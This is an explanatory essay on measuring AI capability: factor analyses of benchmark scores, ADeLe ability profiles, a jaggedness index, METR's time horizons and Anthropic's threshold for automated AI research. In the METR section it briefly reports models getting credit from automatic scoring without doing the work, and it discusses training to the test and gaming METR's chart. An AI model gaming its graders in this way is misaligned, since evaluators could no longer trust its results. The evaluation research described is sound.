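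To see what one number misses, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the scores. This method is related to factor analysis and finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variance, but it doesn't separate out the variance specific to each benchmark. The largest component captured about half the variance. Another, which Epoch named "Claudiness", was barely larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. A single index can't show this pattern of strengths, which fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding and computer work.

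### Whether the factor is only size or date

Big models tend to beat small ones at everything, so a general factor might measure little more than size. Kearns (2025) tested this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 openly available models and 19 kinds of task from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, ranging from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. One factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the factors together explained, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it.

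Kearns then measured how far each score was from what he would expect for a model of that size. The average correlation between these differences across tasks was 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the agreement, but among models of equal size, those that do well on one task still tend to do well on others.

He went further and concluded that the general factor was an illusion produced by model size. In his preferred analysis, size influences a model's capabilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve. This analysis produced three sizeable factors instead of one dominant factor, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the common variance. But when he used the curve and left size out, the shares were almost the same, at 41, 37 and 14 percent. The curve evidently split up the dominant factor, so this result is poor evidence that the factor was only an effect of size.

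His prediction tests are more informative about general ability. He hid one kind of task at a time, estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18, and predicted the highest fifth of scores on the hidden task. The average squared error was 1.16 with his method, 1.47 with principal components and 3.56 with size alone. Both methods that used the other tasks did far better than size, though the difference between those two could easily be chance.

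These were open models, many of them small. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied more advanced models, fixing the hypotheses in advance and using a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. The snapshot had 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, and 12 benchmarks. Four of these were economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks that use tools. The main results come from the only 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

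Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so Zhu adjusted for release date rather than size. The leading factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but the 95 percent interval for the drop ran from −5 to 33 points, so the data can't show how much of the factor is a trend over time. The economic benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu had chosen beforehand.

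The economic benchmarks might still contain something that a single score misses, so Zhu hid each one in turn and predicted it from the other eleven benchmarks. The typical error was 0.474 standard deviations using a plain average of the eleven and 0.433 using three factors. Three factors were more accurate than the average with the simple linear methods that predicted best, but less accurate with methods based on decision trees. A company choosing a model would get most of the available information from the average. However, the eleven predictors included the other economic benchmarks, so the test doesn't show that science and mathematics scores alone would predict performance on paid work.

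### An uneven model with a strong general factor

In Zhu's data, the largest principal component accounts for 79 percent of the variance, but a factor that explains this much can still leave substantial error in predicting individual scores. If a factor explains 80 percent of the variance on a new benchmark, it leaves 0.2 unexplained on the rescaled scores, where the total variance is 1. The typical error in predicting one model's score is the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45 standard deviations.

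Explaining 80 percent of the variance reduces the typical prediction error by only a little more than half, compared with guessing the average score for every model. If models' scores on the new benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the typical error falls from 20 points to 9. The prediction would be off by more than 9 points for about one model in three, and by more than 18 points for about one in twenty. Zhu's measured errors are close to these figures.

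Two benchmarks can correlate perfectly even when every model has a jagged profile. If three models score 70, 80 and 90 percent on law questions and 10, 20 and 30 percent on reading a clock, the correlation is exactly 1, but each model is far worse at clocks than at law. Factor analysis can't detect this gap, because rescaling each benchmark to an average of 0 removes it before the analysis begins. The resulting factor describes how models differ from each other, not how one model's performance varies across tasks. Item response theory would record the clock test as difficult, but the models' scores wouldn't show that people find it easy.

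A model can also depart from a pattern that nearly all the others follow. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 open models to all 14,042 MMLU questions. Ability on the science and mathematics questions correlated at 0.965 with ability on the rest. Most models were about equally far from average on both, and the gap between the two abilities had a standard deviation of 0.19. But for Qwen2-72B, a model tuned for reasoning, the gap was 0.88 in favour of science and mathematics.

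Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mainly measures recall of facts, and that its total score is a poor way to choose a model for reasoning. Their evidence is thin. Their nine measures of wording complexity explained less than 4 percent of the variation in question difficulty. They also found that 11 of the top 50 models by total score (22 percent) were outside the top 50 on science and mathematics. But when they picked subjects at random, the figure was 22.4 percent, so the science and mathematics ranking differs from the total ranking no more than a ranking on random subjects does. A buyer who needs a model for science should still check the science score, because choosing by total score could mean picking one of those 11.

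### Comparing only the best models

Most of these correlations cover both weak old models and strong new ones, but buyers and regulators usually want to compare frontier models. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.9 across all models, and an evaluator looks only at frontier models, whose scores on the benchmark used for prediction are a third as spread out as those of the full set.

1. Over all models, the predictable part of the variance on the other benchmark is 0.9² = 0.81, which leaves 0.19.
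2. Cutting the predictor's spread to a third divides its variance by nine, so the predictable part falls to 0.81 / 9 = 0.09.
3. The unpredictable part is still 0.19, so the total is now 0.28.
4. The predictable share is 0.09 / 0.28, or about 0.32. Its square root is the new correlation, about 0.57.

Statisticians call this range restriction. The prediction is as accurate as before, with a typical error of √0.19, or 0.44 original standard deviations, but it now helps little because the frontier models' standard deviation on the second benchmark is only √0.28, or 0.53. An evaluator who guessed the frontier average for every one of these models would do only slightly worse.

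Epoch AI recognises this problem in its own correlations. One of its benchmarks measures how long a software task models can complete, and covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any two tests would rank those models in the same order. Another, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, whose rankings could more easily differ between tests. A high correlation over six years of progress is good evidence that newer models are broadly better, but much weaker evidence about which of this month's models will be better at a new task.

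### Why scores rise together

Scores correlate partly because models differ in size and in the amount of data and computing used to train them. Models learn from much the same internet text, which covers law, chemistry and programming, so a model that absorbs more of it improves in many subjects at once. Companies also compete on many of the same benchmarks, and a company that can afford good training data for coding can usually afford it for mathematics too.

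Epoch AI's essay on Claudiness contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together only because customers want every ability and developers pay to improve them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference would appear on a task that no developer has worked on, where performance would improve in the deep world but might not in the contingent one.

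Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since heavy work on coding didn't by itself make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark that none of them has trained for, to see whether the scores correlate with those on other benchmarks. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still lists the cause of the correlations as an open question.

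### Saturation and training for the test

Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best systems score too near the top to be told apart. Epoch AI now counts GPQA among the saturated ones. A saturated benchmark can't distinguish a model that just passes from one that could do much harder work, so it is a poor predictor of anything beyond its own tasks. That doesn't necessarily make it a bad benchmark, since models may really have mastered those tasks.

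Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical error in that gap to get a ratio *R*, and defined saturation as *e*<sup>−*R*²</sup>. This score is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. By this measure, nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated, and older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated.

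The count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how large Akhtar and colleagues took the error to be. Benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, so they calculated the error from the square root of the number of questions to keep size from dominating the results. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions on which the best model scores 92 percent and the fifth-best 90, their formula gives a saturation of 0.93, which they class as very high. With the true number of questions, it would be 0.09, which they class as low. When they reran the analysis with the true numbers, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed little, however, so the finding that older benchmarks are more saturated is more reliable than the count.

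Unlike saturation, the effects of training for a test often aren't visible in the scores. Developers could once cheat only by letting a model see the questions. The blogger shash42 argues in *Does "generalization" generalize?* that a description of the kind of question is now enough, because a company can produce training data to match it. The model then does well even on fresh questions of that kind, so keeping the questions secret offers limited protection. Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets didn't resist saturation noticeably better than public ones, though only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private.

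High correlations among published benchmarks can't rule out the possibility that models lag behind on tasks nobody has turned into a benchmark. If one company trains for one benchmark, its model will score higher there than its other scores predict. But if every company trains for every well-known benchmark, no score will stand out in this way. The scores will keep rising together, and the general factor will look as strong as ever, even though performance on other tasks may not have kept up.

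Evidence against it has to come from tasks that developers are unlikely to have prepared for. Epoch AI has one such test, a set of puzzles from a game it hasn't named, and models have improved at them too. It also found that models rebuild large programs nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. Both results suggest that training carries over to some unfamiliar tasks. But a computer can check the answers to puzzles and programs, and Epoch is less sure how well training carries over to work that is harder to verify.

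## Ability profiles that predict performance on new tasks

A single capability score is useful for ranking models, but it gives the same forecast for every question in a benchmark. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare such a score to a high jumper's success rate. A coach who knows only that she cleared 85 percent of her attempts can't tell whether she will clear the next bar, because most of the earlier bars may have been low. If he knows that she can jump two metres, he can predict the result from the height of the bar.

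Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues do something similar for language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature* in April 2026. Using a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), they rate how much each question demands of 18 abilities, estimate a model's level on each ability, and use the ratings to forecast its success on questions it hasn't seen. ADeLe makes explicit a step that quick-probe inferences leave out, by treating success on one task as evidence about another to the extent that both demand the same abilities.

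### Rating the questions

Eleven of the scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks or online, and volume, which is based on how long a competent person would need to answer. A model may answer a familiar question from memory, and it may fail a long one because small slips add up. Ten easy additions marked as a single question are harder to get right than one addition, though they take no more skill at arithmetic. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

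Each of the 18 scales runs from 0, meaning the question doesn't need that ability, to 5 and above. In a preprint of the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) explain that with each step up, about a tenth as many people should be able to answer. Roughly one person in 10 could answer a question at level 2, and one in 1,000 at level 4. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 run from elementary school to graduate school.

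The researchers wrote rubrics with examples for every scale and had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply them to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, covering 63 tasks. They then gave the questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, they keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher rating. They plot the model's success rate on these questions against the level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level of demand at which the curve passes 50 percent. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.

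A model's estimated ability should stay the same whatever mix of easy and hard questions the benchmark contains. Llama answered 62 percent of the relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the level 5 questions 500 times would bring that percentage below 40 but leave Llama's ability at 4.3. The estimate also doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested, whereas adding models can change the result of a factor analysis.

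### From a rating to a forecast

One of the rated questions is about a 58-year-old man's medical case. It has a rating of 5 for knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine, and 4 for natural sciences. It gets 3 for verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and atypicality, and 2 or less for everything else. Suppose that a model has an ability of 4.3 on all 18 scales, and that nobody could guess the answer. The simplest forecasting formula that Zhou and colleagues tried works like this:

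1. On each scale, subtract the demand *d* from the ability *a* and convert the difference into a probability, 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*a* − *d*)</sup>). For applied sciences the difference is −0.7, which gives 33 percent. Natural sciences give 57 percent, and each demand of 0 gives about 99 percent.
2. Add the chance of guessing correctly, here zero, to make 19 numbers.
3. Take the fourth root of each number, average the roots, and raise the average to the fourth power. This gives low numbers more influence than an ordinary average would. The forecast is a 68 percent chance of success.

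A weakness of the formula is that a model's other abilities can make up for one it lacks, even when the task requires it. If the model's ability in applied sciences were only 1, its probability on that scale would fall to 2 percent, and it would be very unlikely to solve a hard medical case. But the forecast would fall only to 62 percent.

For their main forecasts, Zhou and colleagues therefore used a random forest, a large set of decision trees that learn from examples. They trained one forest for each model, using the 19 numbers for each question and whether the model had answered it correctly. A forest can learn that a high medical demand is enough to make a model fail, whatever the model's other strengths. But it never uses the model's 18 abilities, so its accuracy is direct evidence that the ratings are informative and only indirect evidence for the ability profile.

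### Accuracy on new tasks and new benchmarks

The accuracy score is the probability that the forecast was higher for a randomly chosen question the model got right than for one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does using the model's average accuracy, because that gives every question the same forecast. The table shows averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more capable ones. To test forecasts on new tasks and new benchmarks, the researchers left those tasks or benchmarks out of the training data entirely.

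| Forecast based on | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A Llama model trained on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical summaries of the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The ratings predict performance no better than the specially trained Llama model on familiar tasks, but they predict it better on new benchmarks. Their forecast probabilities are also more accurate. On new benchmarks, these were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the Llama model.

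The last row is a stronger baseline, for which Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, this single rating gives about four-fifths of the improvement over guessing that the full set of ratings gives. Most of the method's predictive power on an unfamiliar benchmark therefore comes from general difficulty. The detailed ratings help much more on new tasks from benchmarks the forest was trained on.

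The forecasts are also weaker for o1, the most capable of the 15 models. Their accuracy falls from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a drop from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions. The random forest needs examples of failure to train on, and o1 answered 84 percent of the questions correctly. Today's models are much stronger than o1 and would fail even less often, so using the method now would require harder questions. The researchers suggest a further set of rubrics to subdivide everything now rated 5 or above.

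### How much models reason

Researchers have cited some benchmark results as proof that language models can reason and others as proof that they can't. Zhou and colleagues rated a dozen of these benchmarks and found that they demand very different amounts of reasoning. GSM8K, a set of school word problems often used to show that models reason, is near the bottom of the reasoning scales. The problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, on which every model in the original study did badly, are mostly at levels 4 and 5.

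One DeepSeek model is nearly perfect on GSM8K, but on OlymMATH, a set of competition problems, it solves 62 percent of the easy half and 13 percent of the hard half. Most of the easy problems demand reasoning at about level 3 and most of the hard ones at level 4, and this model's success rate falls fastest between those levels. For a much stronger or weaker model, the same step can lower the success rate by less than 10 points. A sudden drop between two tests may therefore only mean that the model's ability lies between them. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) concludes that both sides of the dispute were partly right.

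A benchmark's difficulty doesn't always come from the reasoning it requires. GPQA, a graduate-level science test, mainly requires expert knowledge. Its harder "Diamond" subset requires more knowledge than the full set but slightly less reasoning, so a high score on it is weak evidence of advanced reasoning.

Length can have the same effect. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper, gave models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs one at a time between three pegs. The models failed once there were enough discs, and many people took this as evidence that they can't reason. Zhou and colleagues found that the larger puzzles mostly increase volume, the length of the task. Seven discs take at least 127 moves, and ten take at least 1,023. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time would solve the smaller puzzle 88 percent of the time and the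 larger one 36 percent of the time, even if no move in the larger puzzle were harder.

Critics could reply that keeping a long plan on track is part of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues don't count this as reasoning by definition, since they rate length on a separate scale. The profiles also measure how hard a problem a model can solve, not how it solves it, so they can't show whether a model reasons its way to its correct answers.

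### Whether human scales fit AI systems

The levels reflect how many people could answer a question, so they rank questions by human difficulty. The order might differ for a model with a jagged profile. To check, Zhou and colleagues took, for each scale, the questions on which that scale had the highest rating, and correlated the rating with the models' success. Higher demand went with lower success on 17 of the 18 scales. The exception was spatial reasoning, for which the benchmarks contained few easy questions.

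Bloom's taxonomy, a scale designed for people that teachers use to sort learning goals into six levels, did worse, scoring only 0.58 on new benchmarks. This is a good reason to judge the ADeLe scales by how well they predict performance rather than how sensible they sound.

A harder problem arises when a model has a weakness that none of the 18 scales covers. Counting the r's in "strawberry" and deciding whether to drive to a car wash would presumably get low ratings on every scale, so the forecast for both would be a confident success. As with the bar exam, the missing ability may be one that nearly all adults share, and Prunty and colleagues warn that such abilities can't be assumed in an AI system. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that two wordings of a question would normally get the same ratings, even if a model answers only one of them correctly.

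A model can also succeed without the abilities a question is supposed to demand. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which reuses the ratings, describes a demand as what a fully competent solver must meet to answer correctly. A model that remembers the answer doesn't need to meet it. The numbers for atypicality, volume and guessing are included partly to account for such cases. A forest that used only those three scored 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. Much of the models' success is therefore predictable without any rating of reasoning or knowledge.

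Using the method in the workplace is harder still, because few employers have thousands of recorded tasks to rate. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six occupational fields which abilities mattered most for their activities, and compared the answers with the profiles of six AI systems. The comparison can suggest where a company might try AI first, but it can't show whether a system is good enough for the job, because the employees judged the relative importance of abilities and not how much of each ability an activity requires.

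### Ratings made by a language model

Prunty and colleagues also raise an objection to using a language model to rate the questions that test language models. If GPT-4o rated a question as easy because it could answer it, the ratings would depend on the performance they are supposed to predict. The researchers reply that GPT-4o only applies criteria written by human experts.

Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which had rated the questions, was the easiest of the 15 models to predict. It was still the easiest when DeepSeek-V3 rated them instead, which suggests that GPT-4o's role as rater doesn't explain the result. The average score on new benchmarks was 0.74 with DeepSeek-V3's ratings, almost the same as with GPT-4o's. Ratings from a small Llama model scored 0.71.

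They also compared GPT-4o's ratings with a consensus of five people on a sample of questions. The agreement was 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random ratings would produce. In one of the odd disagreements, the people thought a question about the results of fertilisation needed no knowledge of applied sciences, while GPT-4o rated that demand at 4. Five people are also a small group, and high agreement can't reveal a mistake that they share with the model. For example, the people and GPT-4o might both rate a question as easy because people find it easy.

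### The assumption that success falls smoothly

The ability curves fall as demand rises partly because the researchers added an imaginary point at level 20, where every model is assumed to fail, and gave it half the total weight when fitting each curve. This is a reasonable guess, since by their rule of thumb only one person in 10<sup>19</sup> could answer a question that hard. But no question is rated above 5, so the curve between 5 and 20 depends on that guess.

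The highest ability estimates are uncertain because some models still succeed more than half the time at level 5, the highest level tested. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of questions right at level 3 and 80 percent at level 5. An S-shaped curve through those two points reaches 50 percent at a demand of 8.4, which is taken as the model's ability. If the model had got 75 percent right at level 5, its ability would be 7.0. A difference of five percentage points would therefore change the estimate by more than a level.

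Unlike an athlete who can clear two metres and will nearly always clear 1.5, a model with an ability of 4 may still fail many questions at level 3. How many it fails depends on how steeply the curve of its success rate falls as difficulty rises, and for knowledge of the social sciences the curves are rather flat. Someone who needs a model to be right 99 percent of the time should therefore look at the whole curve.

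A smooth curve can't represent a fault like the adder's hidden run of errors. Sums inside the run are no more demanding than sums outside it, so they would get the same ratings and the same forecast. A random forest doesn't assume that success falls smoothly as demands rise, but it would also miss the fault because its only inputs are the ratings.

### An index of jaggedness

With 18 abilities per model, it isn't obvious how to say which of two models is more uneven. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a single number. Factor analysis compares models with each other, which hides any weakness they all share. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, compare each model with people instead:

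1. Take the model's score on a task, subtract the human average, and divide by the human standard deviation. The result, *z*, is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person.
2. Clip the result at a limit such as 3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. Otherwise, one superhuman skill could swamp everything else, and a task that people can't do at all could produce an infinite score.
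3. Calculate the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all *N* tasks. This is the jaggedness index, *J* = √(Σ(*z* − *z̄*)² / *N*), where *z̄* is their average.

A model that is equally far above people on every task has an index of 0, and so does one that is equally far below them.

Their example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. People average 6.24 on AIME, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its *z* is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99. On the puzzles, people average 64.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 22.8. The model scored 41 percent, so its *z* is −1.02.

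| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the scores. The gap shrank from 3.01 to 1.82 because Gemini 3 Pro improved more on the puzzles than in mathematics, so by this measure the newer model is less jagged as well as more capable.

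### Why the choice of tasks matters

Morris and colleagues offer the two benchmarks only as an illustration. That caution is necessary because two tasks give only a rough idea of how uneven a model is across everything it can do, and adding a third could reverse the result. If both models scored −3 on some other task, the index would be 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, making the newer model the more jagged one. Its improvement on the puzzles would have widened the gap between its puzzle score and its score on the third task.

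The benchmarks' upper limits also affect the index. A perfect score is worth 2.50 in mathematics but only 1.57 on the puzzles, so a model that made no mistakes on either would have an index of 0.47. This may explain some of the change between the two Gemini models, since the older one was already near the maximum score in mathematics and had much more room to improve on the puzzles.

The indices also depend on the comparison group. The people who take AIME are strong students, while the puzzle scores come from a more ordinary group. If the mathematics scores were compared with those of average adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3, which would raise their indices from 1.50 to 2.01 and from 0.91 to 1.26.

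Morris and colleagues note that individual people are also uneven, but zero on their index represents the average of a whole population. If people's scores on two tasks follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5, a randomly chosen person would have an index of about 0.4 on average. That would be a fairer standard than 0 for deciding whether a model is more jagged than a person.

A serious measurement would need a longer list of tasks and a reason for choosing it. Morris and colleagues discuss lists based on mental abilities, practical skills, and what people use AI for. Psychologists' lists have about ten to twenty broad categories, a manageable number, but they may omit skills that only machines have. A European catalogue of work skills has about 14,000 entries, too many to test or to take in at a glance. Lists based on current use would go out of date as people found new uses for AI.

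Morris and colleagues also suggest measuring how uneven a model seems to the people who use it, and comparing that with its benchmark profile. If users notice weaknesses that don't show up in the benchmark results, the users may be writing poor prompts, or the benchmarks may not include the tasks they care about.

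## Timed software tasks and the threshold for automated AI research

Zhou and colleagues rate each question on 18 scales. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, rates each task on only one, the time a skilled person takes to do it. METR uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent.

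*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed the measure because benchmarks were saturating quickly and there was no good common scale for models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7. Hours and minutes provide that scale, but they are easy to misread. This matters more now that people use such results to judge how close AI systems are to automating AI research.

### Calculating a time horizon

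METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it measures their length. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

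The model then attempts each task six times, within limits on computing and time. Raising the computing limit can lengthen the horizon. METR looks for runs in which the model got credit from the automatic scoring without doing the work, and people review the suspicious ones.

The last step is to fit an S-shaped curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. If a task takes people a time *t*, the model's chance of success is

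1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

where *h* is the 50 percent time horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

Suppose a model succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts at 30-minute tasks and 20 percent of its attempts at 8-hour tasks.

1. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones.
2. According to the formula, the odds are (*h*/*t*)<sup>*k*</sup>. So (*h*/30)<sup>*k*</sup> = 4 and (*h*/480)<sup>*k*</sup> = 1/4, with times in minutes.
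3. Dividing one equation by the other gives 16<sup>*k*</sup> = 16, so *k* = 1.
4. Then *h*/30 = 4, and the time horizon is 120 minutes.

The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. This model's 80 percent horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50 percent horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of METR's paper, the 80 percent horizons were about a fifth as long as the 50 percent ones, so the invented curve is fairly realistic. The model's 99 percent horizon would be 73 seconds. METR doesn't report horizons at 99 percent, because it would need many more very short tasks and a single broken task could distort the result.

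A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would not help with the tasks it always fails. Human time evidently leaves out a lot of what makes a task hard for a model.

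### The shortage of long tasks

The first version of the test had 170 tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the set in January 2026 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new horizons fell within the old margins of error. But as models improved, their results came to depend on the longest tasks, and METR had few of those.

Suppose the invented model above gets the same results on 30-minute tasks, and METR has only ten tasks that take people 8 hours. It has no tasks between those two lengths and none longer than 8 hours.

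| 8-hour tasks solved, out of ten | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 hours |
| 4 | 4.3 hours |
| 5 | 8 hours |
| 6 | 25 hours |
| 7 | 26 days |

Once the model solves more than half of the longest tasks, the curve reaches 50 percent at a task length beyond the data. One more success then moves the horizon from a day to almost a month. METR's real tasks are spread over many lengths, so its estimates are less sensitive to a single result, but they have the same problem.

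METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Earlier margins of error were about a factor of two in each direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models' results are correlated.

The interval was even wider for the next model. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, had forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, her *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She decided that her forecast had been much too low, but she couldn't have determined from the interval alone whether a model had already passed 24 hours. Another weakness, she notes, is that METR has more often guessed how long the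 long tasks take people than timed them.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR published new results in November. The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

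### From tidy tasks to real work

Longer tasks make the measurement more precise, but they still differ from ordinary work. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with complete instructions and results that a computer can score. People at work usually rely on unwritten knowledge, such as what was said in an earlier conversation or the quirks of an old program. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

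That lack of background probably makes METR's human times too long, as METR says. But the average includes only successful attempts, which biases it downward, because the people who gave up would presumably have taken longest.

In METR's own results, models did worse on messier tasks, which had more of the complications of real work. In a follow-up study, their performance fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR found that time horizons grew similarly in other fields, but from different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even if they differed by only a factor of 100, a model with a ten-hour horizon in one field could have a six-minute horizon in another.

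One likely reason is how developers train the models. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. It works best when a computer can check each attempt, and METR's tasks also have to be checkable this way. The test therefore consists largely of the kind of work that is easiest to train for, which makes it a poor way to find out whether models lag on other work.

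*How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that decided the leading models' horizons when the post appeared. Most of them were security puzzles and machine-learning jobs, which OpenAI has said it trains its coding models to do. A company could collect similar tasks, train on them, and raise its model's horizon significantly by getting one or two more right. The post doesn't accuse any company of doing this to look good on METR's chart, since companies have other reasons to want models that can program.

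The objection is strong against reading the chart as a measure of work in general. It is weaker against using the chart to judge whether AI can do AI research, because machine-learning engineering is a large part of that job. Training a model to do this engineering well makes it better at the engineering, even if the training also raises its score.

Researchers also have to decide what is worth doing, and the November update tried to test whether models can do this. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more open-ended tests and told MIT Technology Review that the failures didn't surprise him. The evaluation-design result is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same staff would find a human colleague's proposal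 useful. Still, a complete failure on a task so close to METR's daily work is a good reason not to treat a long time horizon as proof that a model could run a research programme.

### A threshold for the pace of progress

Companies worry about automated research because a model that helps to build its successor could speed up progress, and the successor could speed it up more. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for this. In the version that took effect in July 2026, as summarised by Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, it has two conditions:

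- Anthropic observes or expects that capabilities overall are improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

Testing a single model can't show whether either condition is met. A time horizon describes what a model can do at one point in time, but the threshold depends on how fast a series of models improves and why. Test results still matter, because a model that couldn't do research tasks at all could hardly be causing the acceleration.

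In July, Anthropic concluded in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the testing and safety document it publishes with a model) that the model was below the threshold and not close to substituting for the company's researchers. Anthropic was less confident in its August Risk Report. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, and the company said its research was significantly faster as a result, though not yet twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's clearest evaluations had saturated, so they no longer registered improvements.

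METR read a private version of the report. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

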